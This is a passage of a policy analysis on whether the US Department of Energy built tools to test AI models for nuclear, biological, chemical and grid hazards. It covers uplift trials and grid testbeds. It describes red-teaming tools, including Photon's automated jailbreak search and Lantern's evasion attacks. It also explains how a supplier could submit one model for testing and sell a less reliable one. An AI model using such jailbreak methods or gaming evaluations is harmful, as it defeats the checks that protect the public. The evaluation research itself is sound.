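NNSA's work with Anthropic came into doubt in early 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). DOE does not appear to have announced the outcome. Trump's instruction, as reported,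 was broad enough to cover testing a model for hazards as well as using it for office work.

Some government testing with Anthropic continued despite the dispute, including on secret work. In June 2026 a US official said the company had worked with intelligence agencies on an exercise in which its Mythos model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The exercise concerned cybersecurity, however, and the official did not mention NNSA.

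Anthropic's own publications provide little evidence of whether the testing continued. The contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, list chemical and biological evaluations but no section on nuclear or radiological risk. This omission may reflect a change in what Anthropic reports rather than in what NNSA tests, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already left nuclear weapons out of its four categories of catastrophic risk in February, the same month the company described its NNSA partnership as active.

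The public evidence of NNSA's testing of Claude ends in February 2026. NNSA may have continued after that, or tested other companies' models, perhaps through the TRAINS Taskforce. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would have to update the indicators without help from people who know the secrets behind them.

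## Testing for chemical and biological hazards

Much of the knowledge behind a biological test is in published journals, so a company can write its own questions and lawfully check most of the answers. It is harder to find out whether someone who reads a correct answer could act on it in a laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for people untrained in biology. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

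### Uplift and how to test for it

An uplift test compares two groups attempting the same task. Usually, one group has a model and internet access, and the other has only internet access. If 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The comparison group is needed because a model that repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger, even if its answer looks alarming. Section 4.1(b) did not require such a comparison.

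The least expensive test is a set of questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such sets. One has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%. The other has 108 questions, each describing a laboratory procedure with a serious error and asking how to fix it. OpenAI also gave the second set to 19 scientists with PhDs for comparison. These scores measure what a model can do alone, which may differ from what a person can do with it.

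Researchers can narrow that gap by giving the questions to people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models did much better on written and coding tasks than novices with only the internet. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high, though their accuracy was only just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group. The models made no clear difference on one set of long written answers about virology.

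Expert red-teaming costs more because specialists have to question each model at length and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Experts know which questions to ask and can spot mistakes in the replies, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues at the think tank RAND tried to reduce the cost of expert red-teaming by having software grade models' answers and laboratory protocols.

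In a laboratory trial, people carry out harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as dangerous ones.

| Method | Cost | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low once experts have written it | Low | What a model knows, and whether it improves on earlier models |
| Expert red-teaming | Higher, because each model takes up specialists' time | Medium | What a skilled, persistent user can get from a model |
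| Laboratory trial | Highest, with weeks or months of work | High, apart from the harmless materials | Whether people do better in practice with a model |

### DOE's part in the Homeland Security study

Homeland Security had to consult DOE when evaluating how people could misuse AI to make weapons, and the evaluation was due in late April 2024. On 29 April, the White House credited an "in-depth study" of AI and dangerous biological materials to Homeland Security, DOE and the White House science office. It separately mentioned a Homeland Security report on chemical and biological threats. DOE may therefore have contributed to analysis that the government never released.

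The 24-page report became public on 21 June 2024, according to MeriTalk. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas listed DOE among the collaborators, along with AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. Press accounts do not describe DOE's contribution or any test of a model.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that Homeland Security recommended the government create evaluation standards made up of questions and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also proposed threat training for red teams whose members had passed background checks or held security clearances. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote the recommendations, said that developers wanted to handle such threats well but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". Even if DOE had a mature chemical or biological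 test in April 2024, Homeland Security was not yet treating it as a common standard.

A report that recommends writing test questions is not itself a tool for evaluating models, so contributing to it did not fulfil section 4.1(b).

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

On 10 July 2024, 16 days before DOE's deadline, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that they would test AI models in a wet laboratory, where people handle chemicals and living cells. Los Alamos said the evaluations would support the executive order (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024), so this work is much more clearly linked to the order than most of DOE's testbeds are. Los Alamos had also set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group to study AI's benefits and dangers.

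OpenAI had previously found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in information that could help create biological threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). That work used written tasks. For the new study, OpenAI (2024) planned to have experts and novices carry out standard procedures, such as growing cells or putting foreign genetic material into an organism. Participants would be able to talk to GPT-4o and show it their equipment through a camera.

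Los Alamos published its results after Trump had revoked the order, first in a short summary in July 2025 and then in a paper by Romero-Severson and colleagues in December. The experiment was smaller than the one announced and used different technology. It had ten participants, all Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory work, and no experts. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. The o1 group typed their questions because volunteers in earlier sessions had found the voice and video version distracting. That version had also repeatedly given instructions to press a red button on machines without one.

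Each participant had three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and could try twice. The researchers then checked the samples for the protein. The counts below come from the paper's table of individual results, because its text undercounts the second attempts.

| Result | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
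| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The groups differed by one person on the last measure, which the researchers had defined as success. If o1 had no effect and five of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those five would be in the o1 group by chance half the time. Even the larger gap on the first attempt would arise by chance about one time in four.

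Staff also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably raised the internet group's success rate and left less room for o1 to make a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the work as a pilot. They say the results are "consistent with" uplift, which is fair, although such results are also consistent with no uplift. The summary in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) is less careful and describes the findings as showing ways AI can improve novices' skills.

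The pilot was more useful as a lesson in how to run such trials. The researchers recommended breaking a task into stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that observers can see where a model helps. They also noticed that novices depended on the model for instructions about particular machines, and suggested that a model could refuse to give those instructions. Such refusals would be a guardrail of the kind the order required, but the researchers did not build or test one. Refusals would also inconvenience students and legitimate researchers, who need the same instructions.

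Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that laboratory trials take too long to repeat for every new model. They proposed running a few large trials to identify where models help, then building automated tests for those points. This approach would suit section 4.1(b), which called for tools that could evaluate the next generation of models. They had not produced such a test when they published.

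Los Alamos paid for the study from its own discretionary research programme, and OpenAI provided access to its models. Discretionary funding can let a laboratory start work quickly, but its use here suggests that DOE had not given this evaluation a dedicated budget.

### What a larger trial found

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who graded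 the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial mainly measured whether participants completed three tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered participants, but the trial cannot rule out that they helped. The organisers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

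Other results favoured the models. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

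The task in the Los Alamos laboratory trial was too easy, at least with staff on hand to help, so most of the internet group could finish it. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the full sequence was too hard for almost everyone. Uplift is easiest to detect when some people fail without a model but could succeed with one, and it is hard to predict which tasks will meet that condition.

Active Site's participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These were leading models at the time, but much more capable ones have since replaced them. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that better models could make less often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so some of the difficulty lay in learning manual skills from text. A better model might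 not overcome that difficulty, though one that could watch a novice work might. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and no similar trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

The result also comes from novices working alone, so it is weak evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be further obstacles for an attacker.

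Some researchers think that evaluators already rely too much on the difficulty of practical work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that models can describe in words much of what such a project requires. One success shows that it is possible, but not how many people try and fail, and making an explosive is a different task from producing a virus. The Active Site trial still gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the organisers had expected to be hard.

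Anthropic has taken the cautious side of this argument. It strengthened its safeguards after it could no longer confidently rule out, based on its tests, that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical or biological weapons. A developer can reasonably act before a trial proves that a model gives such help, because a trial takes months and an attack could be catastrophic.

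### Who was supposed to build the tests

The Department of Commerce shared this job with DOE. Section 4.1(a) of the order required Commerce to begin creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as biosecurity. In NSM-25, the White House later gave Commerce's AI Safety Institute the lead on unclassified biological and chemical tests, while DOE led on nuclear risk.

DOE kept a substantial role in classified chemical and biological testing. By 22 May 2025, it was to develop a roadmap for these tests with Homeland Security and the institute. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake a test for the development of a weapon. By 21 July 2025, DOE was also to set up a pilot project to provide the experts, infrastructure and facilities for classified tests. Public sources do not show whether DOE delivered the roadmap or the pilot project.

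NSM-25 did not cancel DOE's duty under section 4.1(b), and DOE could still have met it with a test written by Commerce or a company. But the instruction to start a pilot almost a year after the original deadline suggests that DOE did not yet have an established classified programme in this area, though it may have had unclassified tools.

In October 2025, Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, announced that the Commerce Department's CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, had selected it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks under an agreement worth up to $3 million. CAISI may have wanted additional tests, or ones it could use without cleared staff, so the agreement does not show that DOE had nothing to offer.

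Other DOE laboratories have relevant expertise, but their public work is difficult to connect to section 4.1(b). Livermore inaugurated a biodefence supercomputer on 1 August 2024, six days after the deadline. The Defense Department paid for the machine, which advanced a 2023 agreement with NNSA, according to MeriTalk. A defence official presented it as a way to counter chemical and biological threats rather than to test AI models. The TRAINS Taskforce includes Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest, but its public descriptions do not specify each laboratory's testing role.

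Little is public about DOE's tools for testing chemical and biological hazards. For biology, the record includes a ten-person pilot that was still only a plan when DOE's deadline passed. For chemistry, it includes DOE's contribution to the Homeland Security study but no identifiable DOE test of a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether DOE built other tools and kept them secret or never built them. Secrecy could plausibly explain why DOE would withhold tests that use intelligence about real weapons programmes, but it is a less convincing reason for publishing no details at all. OpenAI has published the size and subject of its virology test without releasing the questions, and DOE could do the same.

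## Testing for hazards to critical infrastructure and energy

AI can endanger the power supply in two ways. An attacker might use a model to plan or carry out an attack on the grid, or a utility might rely on a model that makes a mistake or that someone has manipulated. For example, a program that forecasts electricity demand is of little use to an attacker, but it could leave a city short of power if its forecasts were badly wrong. To test for misuse, evaluators give a model a simulated target and see how far it gets, or how much it helps a person. To test for failures, they give a utility's model its everyday work and then make conditions worse, for instance by feeding it false sensor readings.

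Utilities have begun using language models close to the control room. California's grid operator, CAISO, has a tool called Genie that gathers information from across its system and gives staff real-time recommendations as they review each day's outage requests, according to Latitude Media. If Genie wrongly recommended taking two important lines out of service on the same day, and busy staff agreed, the grid could run short of capacity even without an attacker.

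Section 4.1(b) of the order mainly concerned misuse. Most of the hazards it lists, such as nuclear and biological ones, involve someone using a model to do harm. The word "hazards" could also cover model failures, because a recommendation to switch off the wrong power line is also a dangerous output. But the order addressed utilities' own use of AI separately, in section 4.3(a)(i), which required yearly risk assessments. A testbed that measures only how well a utility's model resists tampering is therefore at best partial evidence that DOE carried out section 4.1(b).

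DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) makes a similar distinction in its current AI programme, AI-FORTS. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into three parts. "Secure From AI" addresses attackers who use AI, including by developing ways to evaluate and stress-test that threat. "Secure AI" protects the models that energy companies use. "Secure With AI" uses AI for defence, such as spotting intruders on a network. DOE links the programme to Trump's policies and to CESER's plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, so it does not show what the department had by July 2024.

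### CESER's 2024 risk assessment

CESER published a summary of its first assessment in April 2024, under the title *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*. It was a review of how energy companies might use AI and what could go wrong, not a test of particular models. CESER set the benefits of using AI to run and protect energy systems against four kinds of risk:

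- **Unintentional failures.** A model makes mistakes without anyone interfering, for instance when the weather is unlike anything in its training data.
- **Attacks on AI.** Someone corrupts a model's training data or feeds it misleading inputs.
- **Hostile uses of AI.** Attackers use a model against energy systems.
- **Supply-chain compromise.** Someone tampers with the software, data or ready-made models that a company buys.

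Only hostile use matches the main concern of section 4.1(b). The other three are about AI that energy companies use themselves, as one would expect from an assessment under section 4.3(a)(i).

In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the assessments that DOE and the other lead agencies had submitted to Homeland Security by January 2024. GAO found that none of them fully addressed the six activities it regards as a foundation for such work. It attributed this partly to Homeland Security's guidance, which did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was.

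Without those two estimates, CESER could list hostile use as a risk but had little basis for ranking it against the other three. Model tests could have supplied part of that basis. For example, if the best available model could not get past the first step of a simulated attack on a substation, CESER would have had a reason to worry more about failures.

### Oak Ridge's centre and the Lantern tool

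Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) dates the official launch of its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) to September 2023. *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research* (Ballard, 2023) reported the launch on 27 September, 33 days before Biden signed the order. The order therefore did not create CAISER, which was an existing centre that DOE could reuse.

One of CAISER's original tasks was to develop ways to test AI tools for weaknesses. Its partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate. ORNL chose four initial subjects: cybersecurity, biometrics (such as face recognition), geospatial intelligence and nuclear nonproliferation. The power grid was not one of them, though the cybersecurity work could be relevant to it.

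CAISER's best-known tool is Lantern, which Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) describe as an interactive workbench for attacking AI models. It specialises in evasion attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model give the wrong answer. The user picks a model, uploads an image, chooses a type of attack and marks the part of the image to alter. Lantern then displays the original, the altered version and the difference between them, so the user can adjust the settings and try again. In one example, the user tries to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. In another, the user attacks a face-recognition model, finds that the changes become obvious above a certain strength, and tunes other settings to hide them.

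Researchers usually judge an attack by its success rate over a large set of images. Young and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because a real attacker may need to fool a model only once and can tailor the attack to a single image. The argument also applies to the grid, where an attack that succeeds at only one substation in 100 could still cause a blackout there.

Lantern is nevertheless weak evidence of testing under section 4.1(b). Both published examples involve images, and a tool for fooling image classifiers does not show whether a chatbot can help someone attack a power station. Young and colleagues do not say when work on Lantern began. Oak Ridge paid for the research from its own discretionary fund, which suggests that the laboratory chose the project itself. Los Alamos funded its biology pilot the same way.

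The main source linking Lantern to critical infrastructure is CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli. He said Lantern would help researchers understand the threat that real cyberattacks pose to critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. He spoke after Chris Wright became Trump's Energy Secretary, and the article still described Lantern as new.

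Begoli also promised a larger tool, Photon, which Oak Ridge introduced on its Frontier supercomputer after Trump had revoked the order. Photon starts with attacks from the scientific literature, refines the ones that work and keeps searching for new weaknesses until the model's performance stops getting worse. It can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, according to ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*. Photon is closer to section 4.1(b) than Lantern is, because a jailbreak can expose a dangerous ability that a model's refusals normally hide. But a successful jailbreak shows only that the model answered, so someone who understands power systems would still have to judge whether the answer could help an attacker.

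### Mjölnir

CESER and Lawrence Livermore launched Mjölnir, a testbed specifically for the energy sector, on 14 April 2026. Users upload a model that helps with energy operations, planning or grid management, and then attack it. According to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised part of the system.

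The first and third are forms of robustness. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand from thousands of meters. A tester could alter the readings from 1% of the meters and measure how much the forecast changes. If it barely changes, the model is robust to that attack. If it changes enough to leave the operator short of power, the utility needs either a better model or a check on its inputs.

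A model that forecasts well can still expose, or leak, its training data. An attacker who queries the model repeatedly might work out whether a particular factory's records were in that data, or reconstruct some of them. For a utility, the data might include customers' habits or the layout of its network.

DOE says Mjölnir lets users see which model is the most robust "and by what margin". That would help a utility choose between two suppliers. The comparison does not show whether either model could help someone attack another utility, so Mjölnir mostly addresses failures and manipulation. Because it tests uploaded models, it also suits small specialised models better than leading commercial chatbots, whose developers rarely hand over the weights.

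### Stormbreaker

On 16 July 2026, CESER and Livermore announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents (AI systems that can take actions such as running software). It tests them in simulated power systems and in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical machinery such as circuit breakers. According to DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), operators can use it to find out how well AI supports defensive tasks and works "in offensive or adversarial contexts".

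Stormbreaker's offensive use makes it the closest public match for the part of section 4.1(b) on infrastructure and energy. It came almost two years after DOE's deadline and 18 months after Trump revoked the order.

| | Mjölnir | Stormbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| What users test | Models for energy operations, planning and grid management | Language models and agents in power systems and operational technology |
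| Developers | CESER and Livermore | CESER and Livermore |
| Likely funder | CESER, though DOE gives no cost | CESER, though DOE gives no cost |
| Start of work | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Actual users | None named | None named |
| Results or technical paper | None cited | None cited |

The $293 million mentioned in DOE's Mjölnir announcement is competitive research funding under the Genesis Mission, not the testbed's budget. Both testbeds are meant for utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers and national laboratories. DOE gives an email address for organisations that want a demonstration of Stormbreaker, but without a paper or published results, nobody outside the project can judge whether the simulations are realistic or the scoring is sound.

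DOE does not say when either project began, so some of the work may date from the Biden administration. In July 2024 the White House said that DOE was already using testbeds to evaluate AI's risks to critical infrastructure and energy security. An early version of Mjölnir could conceivably have been one of them, but nothing in DOE's announcements suggests that it was.

### A worked example

DOE lists six factors that affect how a language model performs: the model itself, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the tools it can use, and the environment it works in. A traditional benchmark gives different models the same challenges, so it varies only the model. Stormbreaker has two methods for varying the other factors, which DOE calls configuration transfer and limit discovery. DOE has not published an example of either method, so the numbers below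 are invented.

Suppose a utility wants a language model to diagnose faults. When a tree falls on a power line, dozens of alarms can go off at once, and the model has to identify the damaged line. The utility tests the model on 100 simulated faults and gives it a program that calculates how electricity flows through the network. The model identifies the right line in 90 cases.

To test configuration transfer, the utility changes one component and keeps everything else the same. It removes the flow program and reruns the same 100 faults, and the model gets 64 right, 26 fewer than with the program. The utility therefore knows not to rely on the model if the program crashes. If it had also rewritten the model's instructions, it could not have told which change caused the drop.

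For limit discovery, the utility gives the program back and removes a growing share of the sensor readings, as a storm might, until the model fails. It counts fewer than 80 correct answers as failure.

| Sensor readings missing | Faults diagnosed correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90 |
| 10% | 88 |
| 20% | 83 |
| 30% | 52 |
| 40% | 31 |

The model's limit is between 20% and 30%, and another run at 25% would narrow it down. Performance drops sharply at that point, so an operator would get little warning. The utility should also read the 48 wrong answers at 30%. Staff could take over if most of those answers were statements that the model lacked the data, but if healthy lines were identified with high confidence as damaged, repair crews would go to the wrong places while the damaged line stayed dangerous.

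A fixed benchmark with complete readings and the flow program available would have produced a single score of 90. A rival model that scored 93 would have looked better, even if its score fell to 50 when a tenth of the readings were missing. The utility would have discovered this during a storm, when it most needed the right answer.

A benchmark's designers could include some faults with missing readings, but they would have to guess in advance where models start to fail. Limit discovery avoids this guesswork because testers can keep raising the difficulty, so it suits the order's requirement that tools be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities.

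DOE acknowledges that fixed benchmarks still have the advantage of like-for-like comparison. If one utility removes sensor readings and another rewrites the instructions, their results cannot be ranked against each other.

The number of possible set-ups also grows quickly with the number of factors. Three options for each of the six factors give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or 72,900 runs if each combination is tested on 100 faults. Changing one factor at a time takes only 13 set-ups (the original plus two alternatives for each factor), or 1,300 runs. But this approach can miss combinations that matter, such as new instructions that help only when the model also has the flow program.

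### What other researchers have found

Research outside DOE supports the idea that a model's set-up affects its performance. *RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven language models on a common problem in grid planning, in which a computer's power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution and an engineer has to find out why. It tested each model as a plain chatbot, a single agent with tools, and a team of agents. Agents with tools generally solved more cases than chatbots. Teams often cost more and took longer than single agents, without consistently doing better.

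A utility that tested only the chatbots would have underestimated these models. Tests for misuse could also underestimate the danger if they cover only conversation, since a model that seems harmless there may be more dangerous once an attacker connects it to software.

In *RestoreBench*, the researchers ran each combination of model, set-up and scenario only once, although language models can answer the same question differently each time. They spent about $978 and chose to cover more combinations rather than repeat them. Small differences between its scores may therefore be due to chance, as may the gap between 90 and 88 in the invented example.

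Scoring is also difficult because a language model can write a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) therefore checks agents' claims against engineering calculations that the agents cannot see. In its trial tasks, agents look for pairs of components whose simultaneous failure would overload the grid. The number of checks is limited, so an agent must decide which pairs to check and when to stop. Stormbreaker would need similar hidden checks for its scores to be meaningful, but DOE has not described how it grades answers.

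Neither benchmark tests whether a model can attack a grid. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) comes closer by evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of five models in simulated digital substations, where equipment communicates through a specialised international standard. The paper argues that existing cyber tests overwhelmingly involve office-style computer systems and so miss the constraints and protocols of operational technology.

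DOE has good reason to have its own test, because a general cyber test would not show whether a model that can break into a company's email can also send a valid command to a circuit breaker. Stormbreaker's methods would work here too. Testers could measure how far a model gets with and without a particular hacking tool, then strengthen the simulated substation's defences until the model fails.

### How such tests mislead

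A simulated grid is usually simpler and tidier than a real one. *PowerAgentBench-SS* uses a standard test network with 39 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect, and *RestoreBench* uses networks with 89 and 118. Engineers' models of a large real grid can have tens of thousands. Real control rooms also have mislabelled equipment, outdated diagrams and decades-old devices. The standard networks appear in many published papers, so they may be in a language model's training data.

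In tests of failures, the tidiness of a simulation probably makes models look better than they are. In tests of misuse, a simulation may make an attack look too easy by omitting the staff who would notice an intruder, or too hard by omitting a forgotten modem with a default password.

Some DOE laboratories are trying to make their tests more realistic. According to NLR, a DOE laboratory and project partner, a CESER-sponsored project led by Lawrence Berkeley includes a "hardware-in-the-loop" testbed, which connects real devices to a simulated grid. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, called Idaho National Laboratory's initiative to test AI-enhanced grid management systems the first of its kind. In August 2026, Sandia announced CESER funding for STAISYS, a new and still unproven project that will put AI tools into emulated energy systems and attack them. The team will also use statistics to estimate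 the uncertainty of the results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*.

Suppliers can also mislead their customers by choosing what to upload. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would diagnose 80% of faults correctly in the long run. If it tests each version on a separate set of 100 faults, the scores will vary by chance, and the best will typically be about 86%. The company can then truthfully advertise that score. It could also submit a careful version for testing and sell a faster, less reliable one. A utility can protect itself by running the test on the exact version it is buying, or by asking Livermore to report every attempt and not just the best.

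Similar caution applies to DOE's own figures. DOE says that C2E2, a tool developed with Sandia, detects and locates cyber threats on the grid "with 95% accuracy". But DOE's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) does not say how many attacks the tool faced, whether they were real or simulated, or how often the tool raised a false alarm. As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, most of the tool's alarms could be false, because real attacks are rare. DOE acknowledges that the tool's language model might invent information, which could cause it to miss a real attack or report one that never happened. It says Sandia will study this next.

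Finally, results go out of date. Begoli pointed out that people need months to assess a model, while an agency may want to start using it within a month. The delay matters more for misuse, since attackers can switch to a better model on the day it comes out, than for a utility that keeps the same version for years, because old results still apply to that version. To keep up with attackers, Livermore would have to run Stormbreaker's offensive tests on each major new model before or soon after its release. DOE has not said whether it plans to do so.

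## What the rescission of January 2025 changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's directives. Section 4.1(b) had been in force for almost 15 months, and DOE's deadline had passed 178 days earlier. The revocation released DOE from having to keep its testbeds running and up to date, but it came too late to affect whether DOE had met the deadline.

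Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The notes to *Definitions* (2021), a section of the U.S. Code on AI, now list the revocation and reproduce the new order in full.

Trump left Biden's national security memorandum, NSM-25, in place until 5 June 2026, when he replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). For more than 16 months after the revocation, DOE therefore still had presidential instructions to test models for nuclear and radiological risks and to prepare classified chemical and biological tests. NSM-25 gave DOE no comparable task for critical infrastructure or energy security, so its duty to test models in those areas ended in January 2025.

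### What ended and what stayed

The rescission ended DOE's obligation to have a tool for each of the six hazards, develop guardrails, and prepare for the next generation of models, but DOE kept whatever it had built under the order. The rescission also removed the basis for the White House AI Council.

The scientists who test models at Livermore or Los Alamos work for the contractors that run those laboratories, and the revocation did not dismiss them. DOE had bought most of its testbed computers for science and kept using them. Agreements with developers also continued until they expired or one side ended them. NNSA and Anthropic, for example, built their nuclear classifier after the order was revoked.

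DOE also kept the powers that Congress had given it. Trump included a standard clause in both Order 14179 and NSPM-11 to protect "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". In February 2025, DOE could still do any model testing that it could lawfully do before October 2023. NNSA's work with industry had probably begun without the order.

The loss still matters, because an agency short of money tends to protect the work it is required to do. A laboratory director choosing between a project the President has ordered and a test nobody requires will usually pick the project. The effect may take years to appear, and the agency may never announce it. A team that loses two people and doesn't replace them can go from testing every model to testing one in three.

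### The administration's reasons and the objections

The administration gave its reasons in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, writing that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". An unofficial copy of the plan is available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy.

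This argument fits section 4.2(a), which made companies report their plans and test results, but it fits section 4.1(b) poorly because that section placed no obligation on any company. The best defence of the administration's position rests on the word "foreshadowed". Once a government department has a working test for dangerous models, somebody is likely to propose that companies must pass it before they sell anything. This prediction is reasonable, and two senators proposed something close to it in September 2025. But it is an argument against a licensing law, and the government can run tests for its own information without one.

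In its *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11, the White House justified the later step by calling NSM-25 outdated and saying it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and created dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Both complaints concern how the government buys and uses AI. The fact sheet gave no reason for dropping the instruction to test models for nuclear risk.

Some of the clearest objections come from the senators behind that proposal, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In September 2026 they told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wanted mandatory testing, which is more than Biden had ordered, so they were criticising reliance on industry more than the revocation itself.

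In its Action Plan, the administration also acknowledged that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and said that understanding them was vital. The disagreement is about who should do the testing and whether it should be mandatory.

### The review of earlier work

In section 5(a) of Order 14179, Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to "immediately review" all actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110. They had to identify any that conflicted with a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose doing so.

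A test for weapons knowledge had a good chance of surviving this review, because national security was one of the policy's stated aims. The order did not require the reviewers to publish their findings, and a programme they approved might not leave a public record, so the most useful evidence is what DOE was still doing afterwards.

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), issued that October, includes three pieces of work that resemble section 4.1(b):

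- NNSA had developed a red-teaming capability to find out how a model could help "a non-state actor or proliferate nation" develop a nuclear weapon.
- DOE was building its own models for nonproliferation work and described them as critical for assessing "nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models".
- CESER, the energy-security office, led an "AI Assurance Testbed" at Livermore that checked models for vulnerabilities and for their suitability for the grid.

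The review evidently did not shut down any of the three, but it could have narrowed or delayed them, which would not appear in a list of surviving projects. DOE also wrote the strategy to show its progress, and the statement that NNSA "developed" its capability does not establish how often NNSA was using it in 2025.

The second item is new evidence on nonproliferation, a hazard listed in the order for which DOE has otherwise described few tools. It isn't clear how one model would assess another. The assessing model might grade answers, write test questions or serve as a comparison for what a specialised model can do.

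The Assurance Testbed in the third item was probably an earlier form of Mjölnir, which the same office and laboratory launched in April 2026. If so, work on Mjölnir began at least six months before the launch, but this doesn't establish whether it began under Biden.

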